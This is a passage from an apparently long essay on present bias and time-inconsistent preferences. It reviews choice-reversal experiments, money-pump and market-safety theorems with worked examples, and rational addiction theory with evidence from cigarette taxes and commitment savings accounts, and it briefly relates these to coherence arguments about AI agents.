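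*Four days later in Cincinnati* (Read, Frederick and Airoldi, 2012) reports the most direct test. It describes two experiments, both run by email to keep participants from influencing one another. In the first, 128 people answered on four consecutive Tuesdays. On the first Tuesday they made four choices: £20 within a day or £21 in a week, £21 in a week or £22 in two weeks, and so on. On later Tuesdays they made the remaining choices again, with the rewards closer. Each week the researchers paid one participant in fifteen for one of their choices.

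In the second experiment, 201 Americans chose between a $20 Amazon gift certificate in three weeks and a $21 certificate in five. Three weeks later, without warning, the researchers let them choose again, between $20 within the hour and $21 in two weeks. The researchers worked in shifts to send the certificates on time.

If present bias were driving the choices, most changes of mind should have been towards the sooner reward, but a Bayesian estimate from both experiments put the share at 50%, with a 95% credible interval from 43% to 58%. The first experiment did reproduce the usual violation of stationarity. On the first Tuesday, 47% took the smaller sum when it was immediate, and 38% or 39% when both sums were delayed. But people did not become clearly more eager for the delayed sums as they drew near.

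Earlier studies had found strong effects, but in different directions. In a 1983 study by George Ainslie and Varda Haendel, patients in a substance abuse programme chose between a sum of money on Friday and 25% more on Monday, and could choose again on Friday. Serdar Sayman and Ayse Öncüler ran a similar test on business students in 2009. In a 1998 study by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, people chose between fruit and junk food a week ahead, and again just before eating.

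| Study | Switches to the sooner or more tempting option | Switches the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Read and colleagues, first experiment (first and final choices) | 44 | 42 |
| Read and colleagues, second experiment | 19 | 20 |
| Ainslie and Haendel, patients | 26 | 4 |
| Sayman and Öncüler, business students | 29 | 66 |
| Read and van Leeuwen, snacks | 70 | 5 |

Read and colleagues suspect that social pressure explains why patients and business students moved in opposite directions, since both groups could discuss their choices. For the snacks, they suggest that the sight or smell of food triggers an appetite, whether or not the food is available sooner. Someone in an odourless room might choose fruit over bacon, then change their mind when they smell bacon frying, even if the bacon will now take longer to arrive. In nature, smelling food and being able to eat it soon nearly always go together,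 so the effect of the smell is easy to mistake for an effect of time.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that people discount money hyperbolically and reverse their choices as a result. They are weaker evidence against present bias about cigarettes or sleep, because receiving a gift certificate within the hour isn't the same as enjoying something within the hour. A person whose appetite depends on a smell can still lose money to a trader who controls the smell.

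### Whether reversing is irrational

Callender goes further and argues that non-exponential discounting is often rational. People who face serious hazards, such as high mortality or uncertain meals and lodging, may do best by discounting steeply and hyperbolically. Tastes and values also change over the years, and Callender doubts that anyone must honour what they used to want. Someone who bought a bright orange car because they had wanted one ten years ago would seem strange rather than rational. Callender also thinks the possibility of exploitation doesn't prove much, because the exploiter would have to know when a person's preferences will change and at what prices, and few of us meet anyone who knows this.

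Callender also shows that someone who discounts exponentially, but at a steep rate, can spend a fortune in one wild weekend without departing from any plan. Coherence arguments give no grounds for criticizing this person. That takes a view such as Greene's, who argues in *'Pure' Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* that the right standard is not to discount for time at all. Some arguments for exponential discounting don't depend on exploitation. For example, Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, derives stationarity from two versions of the idea that a thing's position in time should not matter in itself.

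Much of Callender's case concerns people whose circumstances or values change, or who face real risks. It is weaker for the reversals Strotz had in mind, in which everything turns out as expected. Callender concedes that it makes sense to avoid preferences that sabotage the plan when someone sets an alarm in the evening and can be confident of being much the same person, with the same need for an income, eight hours later. The cinema and the swap-back pump are more like the alarm clock than the orange car. Professional exploiters may be rare, but the cinema example shows that a person can lose without meeting one.

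Hedden rejects the inference from loss to irrationality altogether, using an example adapted from Parfit. A 20-year-old Russian nobleman is a fervent leftist who will receive $100,000 at age 60. He can sign a contract now that will send $50,000 of it to left-wing causes. He knows that by 60 he will be a fervent rightist, able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes. At 20 he prefers to sign, whatever he will do later, and at 60 he prefers to donate, whatever he did earlier. The donations cancel out, and at both ages he would rather keep the money than have both go through.

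This has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Here the two prisoners are the same man at different ages. Hedden argues that an agent's options at any time are only the decisions it can make at that time. A sequence of actions that spans forty years isn't one of those options, so it can't be irrational, just as the two prisoners don't form a single irrational person. Each decision may be rational. But if an agent knows it can bind its later self, deciding to do so is one of its present options, and it would be irrational to pass this up.

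Hedden suggests that the problem with cyclic preferences is that reasons can't support all of them, not that they lose the agent money. If there is more reason to want A than B, and more to want B than C, there must be more to want A than C. No similar objection applies to the nobleman, whose preferences are orderly at both ages. I think Hedden's argument succeeds against the claim that the nobleman is irrational. It is weaker against a prediction about what agents like him will do, because he loses the $100,000 whether or not he is irrational, and at 20 he has a strong motive to find a way to constrain his later choices.

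### Whether a planner would repair itself

The same motive applies to present bias, and the quasi-hyperbolic weights show which change a planner would want. On day 0, the coming days have weights βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. These are exponential weights multiplied by β, and β cancels out when the agent compares one future day with another. The agent therefore wants its future selves to discount exponentially. If it could rewrite itself without sacrificing anything, it would keep its bias toward the present today and remove it from every later day. Strotz saw the same pattern in people's resolutions that begin "starting next" week or month, and in the US Army's practice of giving volunteers a furlough as soon as they enlisted.

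An agent with a hyperbolic discount curve would make a different change. It would fix the weights of all future dates as they look on the day of the rewrite, much as Alice does when she grows more patient with age. In both cases the agent ends up with one utility function over dated outcomes, as Omohundro's account of self-repair predicts, but which function depends on when it can rewrite itself. The agent that was due 60 on day 10 would lock in the 100 if it could rewrite itself on day 0. If it could first do so on day 10, it would take the 60 and reform itself from the next day.

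The agent may also never do the rewrite. Suppose the rewrite lowers the agent's utility by 10 on the day it is done and raises it by 2 on every later day up to some distant date. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, waiting until tomorrow makes the loss count as 5 rather than 10 and gives up one day's gain, which counts as 1, so waiting looks better by 4. A naive agent therefore decides to do the rewrite tomorrow, and makes the same decision each day until too few days remain for it to be worthwhile. A sophisticated agent knows that it might keep delaying, and would rather take the loss of 10 at once than wait more than five days.

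## The present-biased planner in a competitive market

The trader who charged the present-biased agent for swapping and then swapping back had no rivals. Rivals could have undercut each other by offering the same swaps for smaller fees. Laibson and Yariv (2007) proved in *Safety in Markets* that this kind of competition protects even people with very erratic preferences. In a competitive equilibrium, where supply matches demand at prices that no single trader can influence, nobody makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with. The theorem allows preferences to be inconsistent but requires them to be time-separable, meaning that a person's utility is a sum of terms, one for each date.

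### One customer, with and without competition

Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, compares a monopolist with a competitive market, using a naive planner who lives for three periods. Call her Beth, and multiply Laibson's quantities by twenty. She is due to receive 60 units of consumption in period 1, 40 in period 2 and 20 in period 3. Consuming *c* units in a period gives her utility ln *c*, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, she maximizes

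ln *c*₁ + 0.5 ln *c*₂ + 0.5 ln *c*₃ in period 1, and

ln *c*₂ + 0.5 ln *c*₃ in period 2.

In period 1 she wants equal amounts in periods 2 and 3, but when period 2 arrives she wants twice as much then as in period 3.

Suppose a single trader makes Beth one take-it-or-leave-it offer in each period. The first offer evens out her later consumption but reduces the total by 3.48 units, the most she will give up. The second moves consumption back towards period 2 and reduces the total by another 3.21 units. Beth accepts both and ends up with less in every period than if she had never traded.

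| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What Beth starts with | 60 | 40 | 20 | 120 |
| Monopolist, after the first trade | 58.26 | 29.13 | 29.13 | 116.52 |
| Monopolist, after the second trade | 58.26 | 36.70 | 18.35 | 113.31 |
| Competition, after the first trade | 60 | 30 | 30 | 120 |
| Competition, after the second trade | 60 | 40 | 20 | 120 |

In the competitive case, traders undercut one another until a unit in one period costs exactly a unit in another, so Beth makes two pointless trades but loses nothing.

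A sophisticated Beth would lose nothing to the monopolist either. She knows that in period 2 she will want to divide what is left two to one. The amounts 40 and 20 are already in that proportion, so the monopolist has nothing to sell her.

### Why the theorem holds

*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) sets out the theorem's assumptions for three periods. Each period's self has a time-separable utility function whose terms are continuous, strictly increasing and strictly concave, but can otherwise differ freely between selves. Everyone knows the future prices, and those prices don't change between periods 1 and 2. Laibson and Yariv allow people to hold any beliefs about their own future behaviour.

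The idea behind the proof is mostly bookkeeping:

1. Everyone trades at the same prices, so each trade exchanges things of equal market value. If all prices are 1, Beth can exchange her 60/40/20 only for other combinations that cost 120.
2. She never throws wealth away. If her period-1 self didn't want to leave something to her later selves, she could consume it at once, which would give her more utility and leave her later preferences unchanged.
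3. So what she consumes over the three periods costs 120 in total.
4. Anything that gave her less in some period and no more in any other would cost less than 120, so she can't end up with it.

None of these steps requires Beth to want the same thing from one period to the next. The same reasoning applies to Ahmed's pump. Alice lost because she got only 1.5 Thursday units for each Wednesday unit she gave up, but had to give 4 Thursday units for each Wednesday unit she bought back. Competing traders would close that gap and so stop the pump.

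The second step fails without time-separability. Selden and Wei adapt a counterexample from Laibson and Yariv, in which the period-1 self cares only about consumption in period 3, while the period-2 self maximizes ln(*c*₁ + α*c*₂ + *c*₃) + *c*₂. Let α be 0.5, let all prices be 1, and suppose the person owns 0.8 units of period-3 consumption and nothing else. If the period-1 self does nothing, the period-2 self will trade 0.6 units for period-2 consumption, leaving only 0.2 for period 3. If the period-1 self destroys 0.3 units, the period-2 self will be poor enough to keep the remaining 0.5 for period 3. Consuming the 0.3 in period 1 wouldn't work, because it would make the period-2 self want less in period 3. The period-1 self foresees this and destroys 0.3 units, so the person ends up with 0.5 units in period 3 and nothing in the other periods. This outcome is dominated at market prices,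 since the person could have had 0.8 units in period 3.

If each trade costs 1 unit, a naive Beth pays twice and ends up with 59.5, 39 and 19.5, which is less in every period than she started with. A sophisticated Beth doesn't trade, because she knows she would trade back. *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson 2004), an earlier version of the paper, concludes that when trading is costly, such losses are plausible only for people who misjudge their own future behaviour.

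### One utility function for a planner who changes her mind

Selden and Wei show that a planner like Beth can also look consistent. Suppose she has logarithmic utility and 120 units of wealth to spend over the three periods, and every price is 1. She then divides her spending in proportion to the weights she puts on the periods. In period 1 her weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so she plans to consume 60, 30 and 30. In period 2 she has 60 left and her weights are 1 and 0.5, so she consumes 40 and leaves 20 for period 3.

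If she is sophisticated, she foresees this division, but it doesn't change what she does in period 1. Let *w* be the amount she leaves for later. She knows she will split it into 2*w*/3 and *w*/3, so in period 1 she maximizes

ln *c*₁ + 0.5 ln(2*w*/3) + 0.5 ln(*w*/3) = ln *c*₁ + ln *w* + a constant.

The split affects only the constant. She still consumes 60 in period 1, so naive and sophisticated planners both consume 60/40/20.

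We can now look for one unchanging function, ln *c*₁ + *a* ln *c*₂ + *b* ln *c*₃, that produces the same consumption.

- In period 1 Beth gives the two later periods a combined weight of 0.5 + 0.5, so *a* + *b* = 1.
- In period 2 she gives period 3 half the weight of period 2, so *b* = *a*/2.

Therefore *a* = 2/3 and *b* = 1/3. The weights 1, 2/3 and 1/3 divide 120 into 60, 40 and 20. For other values of β and δ, the same two conditions give *a* = βδ(1 + δ)/(1 + βδ) and *b* = βδ*a*.

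The function also gives the right answer at all other prices and all levels of wealth. This makes it much more informative than Shah's construction, which requires knowing in advance everything the agent will do. Selden and Wei call a planner like Beth effectively consistent, meaning that her consumption is the same whether she chooses naively or sophisticatedly, and that one unchanging utility function accounts for it.

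The weights 1, 2/3 and 1/3 are consistent with Strotz's result even though they aren't exponential, because they belong to dates rather than delays, like the fixed weights that kept Alice safe from the pump. They also depend on how many periods there are. With a fourth period and the same β and δ, the general formula gives weights of 1, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Adding a period at the end of Beth's life therefore changes how the fitted function compares periods 1 and 2, although her own rule for comparing the present with the future stays the same.

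The example depends on logarithmic utility. Selden and Wei show that with other utility functions from the same standard family, naive and sophisticated planners consume different amounts and no single function fits. They do find other cases that work, including one where utility is linear in last-period consumption.

### Where the description breaks down

Suppose Beth is offered a lock that commits her to her period-1 plan. If she is sophisticated, she knows that without it she will consume 60/40/20, and she would give up as much as 3.48 of her 120 units to divide the rest in the proportions 60/30/30. An agent whose real utility function had the weights 1, 2/3 and 1/3 would refuse the lock even if it were free, because it already prefers 60/40/20. The two agents make the same purchases at any prices, but only the sophisticated Beth wants to restrict her future choices. Laibson, in *Golden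 Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, treats this wish as a general consequence of hyperbolic discounting and studies how people can satisfy it by holding assets that are hard to sell.

A naive Beth wouldn't pay for the lock, since she expects to keep to her plan without it, but her trades show that she doesn't keep to it. Suppose she saves by buying bonds that pay out in period 2 or period 3. She buys 30 of each, then sells 10 of the longer bonds in period 2 to pay for extra consumption. A sophisticated Beth without a lock, or an agent with the fitted utility function, would buy 40 of the shorter bonds and 20 of the longer ones and never need to sell.

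The monopolist can also tell naive Beth from the agent with fixed weights. The first offer in the table leaves Beth no worse off by her period-1 preferences, but the agent with fixed weights would refuse it. Selden and Wei therefore note that an effectively consistent person is still open to a carefully chosen series of trades outside the market.

Yariv and Laibson find that, under mild conditions, a time-consistent model can account for any pattern of demand in a market, but will predict poorly across markets if people's preferences are inconsistent. Tests for particular kinds of inconsistency can also be unreliable. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2025), in *Revisiting the Non-Parametric Analysis of Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, show that an earlier test for sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic consumers is too lax.

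### Losses that competition doesn't prevent

The theorem rules out ending up with strictly less, but people can still end up worse off by their own standards. In Laibson's example, a sophisticated planner starts with 50/40/30 over three periods. In competitive equilibrium she ends up with 60/40/20, which all three of her selves consider worse. The period-3 self has less to consume, and the period-2 self has less to look forward to. The period-1 self gains ln(60/50), or about 0.18, from consuming more, but loses 0.5 × ln(30/20), or about 0.20, from the cut in period 3.

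She trades because she can't stop her period-2 self from trading. If she consumed only 50 in period 1, her period-2 self would divide the remaining 70 into about 47 and 23, so she can't keep the original 40 and 30. She therefore prefers to consume 60 in period 1, but she would have been better off without a market.

Loans can cause larger losses, because a lender can offer a contract instead of a single price. Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka's *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets* describes a model in which borrowers take a loan now and repay it over two later periods. When borrowers sign, they give both repayments equal weight, but when the first is due, they give less weight to the second. Suppose that repaying *x* dollars in one period is as unpleasant as losing *x*²/200 dollars of consumption today, and that when the first repayment is due, borrowers give the second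 half as much weight as the first.

A sophisticated borrower takes $200 and commits to repaying $100 in each period. At signing, the loan is worth 200 − 50 − 50 = $100 to her. A naive borrower takes $300, with a choice between repaying about $173 in the first period and nothing later, or $100 in the first period and $200 in the second. She expects to choose the first option, which would make the loan worth 300 − 150 = $150. When the first repayment is due, the second option is just as attractive, because its cost is 50 + 0.5 × 200 = 150, and she takes it. By her standards at signing, the loan was worth only 300 − 50 − 200 = $50.

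The lender makes no profit, since it lends $300 and gets $300 back. A more honest lender can't win this borrower over with the $200 loan, because she believes the other contract is worth $150. The same thing happens even if she underestimates her present bias only very slightly, since the lender can set the terms so that slightly more patience would lead her to choose the early repayment.

The best-known evidence that people pay for such mistakes comes from gyms. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier, in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), followed 7,752 members of three US health clubs over three years. Members who chose a flat monthly fee of over $70 went an average of 4.3 times a month. They paid more than $17 per expected visit when they could have paid $10 with a ten-visit pass, which would have saved them an average of $600 over their membership. Members on monthly contracts paid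 higher fees for the right to cancel each month, yet they were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than members who had committed for a year.

A sophisticated person might choose a flat fee to encourage themselves to go, since each additional visit is then free. But this doesn't explain why people would pay extra for a right to cancel that they are slow to use. Heidhues and colleagues agree with DellaVigna and Malmendier that naivety about future tastes is the most plausible explanation. They also cite a study by Mattia Nardotto in which people with overly expensive gym contracts overestimated their future and past attendance, and experience did little to improve their choices.

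Longer contracts may reduce the damage. Gottlieb and Zhang (2018), in *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents*, study partly naive consumers who sign binding contracts with competing firms. In each period the consumer expects to choose an option with early payments, but then chooses one that postpones them. Firms anticipate this when they set the terms. The consumer keeps postponing payments until the last period, when no further delay is possible. The resulting consumption is the same as that of a time-consistent person who discounts the last period by an extra factor of β and otherwise discounts normally.

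Suppose again that utility is logarithmic, β = 0.5, δ = 1 and the interest rate is zero. With three periods and 120 units, the consumer gets 48, 48 and 24, whereas her long-run preferences, which leave out present bias, favour 40 in each period. By those preferences, this is as bad as losing 4.8% of her wealth. With 30 periods and the same average wealth per period, the equivalent loss is 0.6%, and with 365 periods it is 0.05%. She mispredicts her own behaviour in every period except the last, but only the last period's consumption is far from the level her long-run preferences favour.

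Gottlieb and Zhang point out that most earlier models have just three periods, although researchers usually take each period to last no more than a day. Gottlieb and Zhang leave open whether real markets harm present-biased consumers as little as their result implies. If these consumers do suffer large losses in long contractual relationships, the usual models must be missing something.

### What this means for the coherence argument

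Whether someone can exploit Beth therefore depends on her environment as well as her preferences. With the same β and starting wealth, she loses 6.69 units to a monopolist, 2 units to trading costs when each trade costs 1 unit, and nothing in a competitive market without trading costs.

This is a problem for any argument that infers coherence from the absence of exploitation. According to Laibson, economists have used money pumps to rule out unusual preferences by arguing either that people with such preferences will go bankrupt and so won't matter much to the economy, or that such preferences must be rare because we rarely see people trade themselves into poverty. Neither argument works in a competitive market, where Beth keeps all her wealth and her preferences still change. Conversely, *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) notes that the existence of a money pump isn't always a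 compelling sign of limited rationality.

Applied to agents like Beth, the first premise of the coherence argument about AI is that they are liable to pursue dominated strategies. This premise must specify whom they trade with and on what terms. Defenders of the argument could reply that a highly capable agent should be safe in any environment, even one an adversary has designed to exploit it. That may be reasonable to expect, but it requires more than avoiding the losses the agent actually encounters. An agent can also protect itself without changing its preferences, for example by asking for competing offers. Where trading is costly, Yariv and Laibson's result suggests that losses push agents to predict their own behaviour correctly, which they can do while remaining inconsistent.

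Effective consistency also weakens the further premise Bales identified, that knowing an agent acts as an expected-utility maximizer helps predict what it will do. The weights 1, 2/3 and 1/3 predict Beth's consumption at any market prices, but they lead to the wrong prediction about whether she would change her future self if she could.

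## The rational addict

Addiction looks even harder than Beth's case to describe with one fixed utility function, because an addict's tastes seem to change with every dose. But in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) argued that even strongly addicted people usually look ahead and maximize utility with stable preferences. If so, addicts are as coherent as anyone. One utility function describes what they do, no trader can pump money from them, and they have no use for a lock on their later choices.

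### Utility that depends on past use

In the model, utility at any moment depends on *c*, the current use of the addictive good, on *y*, the consumption of everything else, and on *S*, a stock that sums up past use. The stock grows with use and wears off over time:

rate of change of *S* = *c* − *mS*

Here *m* is the rate at which the effects of past use disappear. Becker and Murphy also let people spend money to reduce the stock faster. The person discounts future utility exponentially, at a rate *r*, and chooses the path of use that gives the highest total discounted utility over their lifetime.

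For a harmful good such as cigarettes, a larger stock of past consumption lowers utility and earnings but makes the next cigarette more enjoyable. A smoker's craving can therefore grow for years while their underlying preferences stay the same. The same utility function ranks their possible smoking histories throughout, and because they discount the future exponentially, they carry out their original plan.

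A rational smoker counts the future harm of a cigarette as part of its price. Since a larger stock can make further smoking more harmful as well as more enjoyable, past use raises present use only if the extra enjoyment outweighs the extra harm. Economists call this adjacent complementarity. With a quadratic utility function, it holds when

(*r* + 2*m*) × *A* > *B*

where *A* is the amount by which each unit of stock raises the marginal utility of use, and *B* is the rate at which the marginal harm of the stock grows. Becker and Murphy define a good as potentially addictive for a person exactly when this condition holds. People who discount heavily are more prone to addiction, and the same good may be addictive for one person but not another. The definition also covers beneficial habits, such as jogging and religion.

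### Two smokers on either side of a threshold

Suppose *c* is measured in cigarettes a day, *m* is 0.5 a year and *r* is 0.3 a year. After subtracting the cost of the cigarettes, let yearly utility from smoking be

12*c* − 10*S* − 0.5*c*² − 0.2125*S*² + 0.65*cS*

The condition holds here, since *A* is 0.65, *B* is 0.425, and 1.3 × 0.65 is 0.845. Solving Becker and Murphy's equations with these numbers gives the smoker's best rule, *c* = 0.6*S* − 2. The stock stays constant when *c* = 0.5*S*. Both equations hold only at a stock of 20 and ten cigarettes a day.

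This is a steady state, but an unstable one. A smoker with a stock of 22 smokes 11.2 a day, when 11 would keep the stock constant, so the stock grows. A smoker with a stock of 18 smokes 8.8, when 9 would keep it constant, so the stock shrinks. After *t* years, the stock's distance from 20 has grown by a factor of *e*^(0.1*t*).

| Year | First smoker's stock | Cigarettes a day | Second smoker's stock | Cigarettes a day |
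|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.0 | 11.2 | 18.0 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 23.3 | 12.0 | 16.7 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 25.4 | 13.3 | 14.6 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 29.0 | 15.4 | 11.0 | 4.6 |

The rule omits the constraint that nobody can smoke fewer than zero cigarettes. Including it would slow the later part of the second smoker's decline, but wouldn't change its direction.

The two smokers have the same utility function, and each follows the best available plan. A small event can move either one onto the other's path. A permanent price rise that lowers the utility of each cigarette by 0.1 units moves the threshold from 20 to 24, which puts the first smoker on a path to quitting. A stressful year that adds 4 to the second smoker's stock puts that smoker on the rising path. Becker and Murphy suggest that peer pressure in adolescence, or service in Vietnam, can permanently addict people in this way, although most veterans who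 had used drugs there stopped after coming home.

With a quadratic function, the first smoker's use would rise forever. If complementarity weakens as the stock grows, use instead levels off at a second, stable steady state. Few people then remain light users for long. This fits cigarettes and cocaine, whose users tend to be either heavy users or on their way to abstaining.

### Quitting at once and eating in cycles

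When complementarity is stronger still, the utility function stops being concave, and a jump in consumption at a critical stock replaces the unstable steady state. Just above that stock, the best plan involves heavy use later, which makes heavy use worthwhile now, but someone just below it plans to use little later and so has no reason to use heavily now. A modest price rise can move someone across this threshold, and if the jump is large enough, they stop at once. Becker and Murphy conclude that a weak will isn't needed to explain quitting cold turkey, because the addict accepts a large short-term loss in return for a larger long-term gain.

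The rational addiction model needs two stocks to produce binges. For overeating, one is weight, which changes slowly and reduces the desire to eat. The other is "eating capital", a habit that builds and fades quickly and increases that desire.

1. A thin person starts eating more, and the habit grows faster than the weight.
2. Weight catches up, and eating levels off and starts to fall.
3. The habit fades quickly, which keeps eating low even after weight begins to drop.
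4. Once weight is low enough, eating picks up and the cycle starts again.

The person foresees all of this and has no reason to depart from the plan.

Becker and Murphy also discuss addicts who want to quit but can't, comparing them to single people who want to marry but can't. In their view, both will make the change once they find a way to raise its long-term benefits far enough above its short-term costs. They regard failed attempts to quit as experiments with methods, such as chewing gum or attending a clinic. Their model also allows for unhappy addicts. A bereavement may have driven someone to drink, but according to the model that person would be even unhappier if someone stopped them from drinking.

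### The evidence from cigarette prices

Becker and Murphy's theory, unlike theories of short-sighted habit, predicts that smokers will cut down before an expected price rise. Part of the benefit of smoking this year is that it makes next year's cigarettes more enjoyable. If cigarettes will cost more next year, a rational smoker expects to smoke fewer of them, so smoking this year has less of that benefit. A short-sighted addict responds to past prices, because they affected the current habit, but not to future ones.

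Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1990) tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, using annual cigarette sales per head in US states from 1955 to 1985. Their equation relates each year's sales to that year's price and to sales in the years before and after. Unobserved influences on smoking can persist from year to year, which would make sales in neighbouring years move together even if neither affected the other, so they used past and future prices to isolate the price-driven changes in past and future sales.

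They estimated that a permanent 10% price rise reduces smoking by 4% in the short run and 7.5% in the long run. A 10% rise lasting only one year reduces smoking by 3% that year, 1.5% the year after, and about 0.7% the year before. They took the drop in the year before as strong evidence against short-sighted addiction, since a smoker who ignores the future has no reason to cut down before the price goes up.

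The size of the effect fits the theory less well. In the model, a one-year price rise should affect smoking less in the year before than in the year after only because people discount the future. The ratio of the two effects, 0.7 to 1.5, implies that smokers give next year about half the weight of this year. In Antidismal's *Kevin Murphy on rational addiction* (2009), a blog repost of an interview, Murphy describes people as "mostly rational" and says that they take account of future prices, though not quite as much as the theory predicts.

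### Milk, eggs and oranges

*An empirical analysis of milk addiction* (Auld and Grootendorst, 2004) applied the same kind of equation to Canadian data on goods that nobody considers addictive. Milk, eggs and oranges all appeared to be rationally addictive, and milk appeared more addictive than cigarettes.

This is probably because total consumption of most goods changes slowly. This year's milk sales resemble last year's and next year's, so next year's figure helps to predict this year's even if no milk drinker looks ahead. Using prices to isolate the link between future and current consumption should prevent this error, but in Auld and Grootendorst's simulations the method still tended to indicate rational addiction when consumption was persistent, or when even a small part of the variation in prices was a response to demand.

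Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, defend the theory by arguing that the equation is at fault. It has infinitely many solutions, and all but one eventually diverge. Dragone and Raggi estimate the stable one, which relates current consumption to past consumption and to past, current and future prices. On the same Canadian data, only cigarettes pass their test.

Their reply shows that the earlier equation was a poor test, but cigarettes and milk differ less sharply than the verdicts suggest. The estimated coefficient on next year's price is −0.14 for cigarettes, with a standard error of 0.015, and 0.285 for milk, with a standard error of 0.169. Milk fails because its estimate, though not close to zero, is imprecise.

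### Smokers who look ahead and still change their minds

Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, doubted that smokers in the state sales data could have known next year's prices. Of 160 increases in state cigarette taxes between 1973 and 1996, legislatures passed only eight at least a year before they took effect. States and tobacco companies may also raise taxes and prices where smoking is already falling, which would link future prices to current smoking even if smokers had no foresight. When Gruber and Köszegi replaced prices with taxes and allowed each state its own trend, the estimated effect of future taxes on current smoking had the opposite sign.

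Gruber and Köszegi designed a better test using the period between when a tax increase passed and when it took effect. Sales figures for this period were misleading because people stocked up. In November 1988, California announced that its cigarette tax would rise from 10 to 35 cents a pack in January. Monthly sales per person went from 6.68 packs in November to 8.71 in December, then fell to about 6. So they used birth records from 1989 to 1996, which showed how much mothers smoked. Smoking among these women fell after legislatures passed a tax increase but before it took effect, and this result survived the checks that the earlier one had failed.

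This is good evidence that at least some smokers look ahead. But when Gruber and Köszegi gave the smokers in Becker and Murphy's model quasi-hyperbolic discounting, they found that these smokers also cut down ahead of a price rise, provided the good is addictive enough.

A small example shows why the test can't separate the two kinds of smoker. Suppose someone smokes for two years and suffers the harm later, in proportion to how much they smoked. Within each year, every additional daily cigarette is worth 1 unit less than the one before. Each daily cigarette in the first year makes every cigarette in the second year worth 0.5 units more. If the second year's price rises by the equivalent of 1 unit of utility per cigarette, and *w* is the weight the smoker gives to the second year, then smoking in the first year falls by

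0.5*w* / (1 − 0.25*w*)

A smoker who gives the future full weight (*w* = 1) cuts down by 0.67 cigarettes a day. A smoker with *w* = 0.5 cuts down by 0.29, whether present-biased (β = 0.5, δ = 1) or discounting steadily (β = 1, δ = 0.5). Only a smoker who gives the future no weight doesn't cut down. The state sales data imply a weight of about one half, so they fit a consistent but impatient smoker and a present-biased one, who will depart from any plan to quit next year, equally well.

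In principle, researchers could tell these smokers apart by how they respond to price rises at different distances in time, but Gruber and Köszegi's estimates were too imprecise for that. Dragone and Raggi acknowledge that their test doesn't distinguish them either.

The two models imply different cigarette taxes. If smokers are consistent, a government that wants to maximize welfare should tax cigarettes only for the harm smokers do to other people. If smokers are present-biased, it should also count the harm they do to their later selves. Gruber and Köszegi estimate that harm at about $30 a pack, roughly a hundred times the cost to others, and calculate that even modest time inconsistency would justify a tax at least $1 a pack higher. Laibson and Yariv's theorem about competitive markets doesn't apply to present-biased smokers, because it assumes time-separable utility, which addiction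 rules out.

### Paying to make smoking worse

Demand for commitment distinguishes the models more directly. Gruber and Köszegi separate quitting aids, which make not smoking less unpleasant, from self-control devices, which make smoking worse. A rational addict might well buy nicotine patches, or anything else that reduces the stock. But they have no reason to pay for a penalty on smoking, because they are time-consistent and will carry out their best plan anyway. Yet people bet with friends that they will quit, and in one study smokers tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above their daily limit.

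*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tested the demand for such a penalty with 2,000 smokers on the Philippine island of Mindanao. A local bank offered 781 of them, chosen at random, a savings account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. Clients got their money back if they then passed a urine test for nicotine. If they failed, the bank gave the money to charity.

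Eighty-three people, 11% of those offered the account, signed up. By the end, the average client had deposited about 550 pesos ($11), roughly a fifth of a month's income and about what they would have spent on cigarettes in six months. Only 29 of the 83 passed the test. Even so, in a surprise test six months later, with no deposits at stake, people who had been offered the account were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group. The control group's pass rate was between 8.9% and 14.7%, depending on how the researchers counted people who missed the test.

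Opening this account is a dominated strategy for a time-consistent smoker who cares only about cigarettes and money. At best, the smoker gets the deposit back without interest, and at worst, loses it. A sophisticated present-biased smoker has a reason to sign, because the threat of losing the money may change what they do later. The 54 clients who failed the test resemble the smoker with the unopened patches. They lost their deposits, although some reported smoking less.

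Some clients may have signed up because the account was a convenient way to save. Bank staff visited most clients every week to collect deposits, and 12% of people offered this service signed up, compared with 4% of those who would have had to go to a branch. One man said he first joined to save for medicine for his wife, who had cancer. Still, the bank could have attracted savers without the threat of forfeiture. People who already tried to avoid situations that made them want to smoke were also more likely to sign up, although this link was weaker once the researchers allowed for other differences. The trial is good evidence that some smokers want to bind themselves, but it doesn't show that most do. The 89% who declined may have been content to smoke, overconfident about quitting alone, or wary of the bank.

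Evidence also suggests that smokers are overconfident about quitting. Gruber and Köszegi cite a survey of American high school seniors who smoked, in which 56% said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31% had quit by then. Of the students who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of those who had expected to quit were still smoking, compared with 72% of those who had expected to continue. Adult smokers try to quit on average about every eight and a half months, and more than half of serious attempts fail within a week. Becker and Murphy can treat these attempts as experiments, but Gruber and Köszegi point out that people would need this many only if they learned remarkably slowly.

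### Whether the model need only predict

The philosopher Jon Elster objected that rational addiction theory can't accommodate the ambivalence of many addicts, who want more control over their behaviour. He also thought its view of preferences was conceptually incoherent. The economist Ole Rogeberg attacked the theory's account of what causes addiction. In a message posted on Andrew Gelman's blog (2009), he pointed out that, under the theory, people inject rising amounts of heroin because they have planned their future consumption and found this to be the best way to adjust their "addiction stocks". In *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously* (2004), he called such theories unfalsifiable and complained that economists defend the theories' wildly inaccurate assumptions with ad hoc stories.

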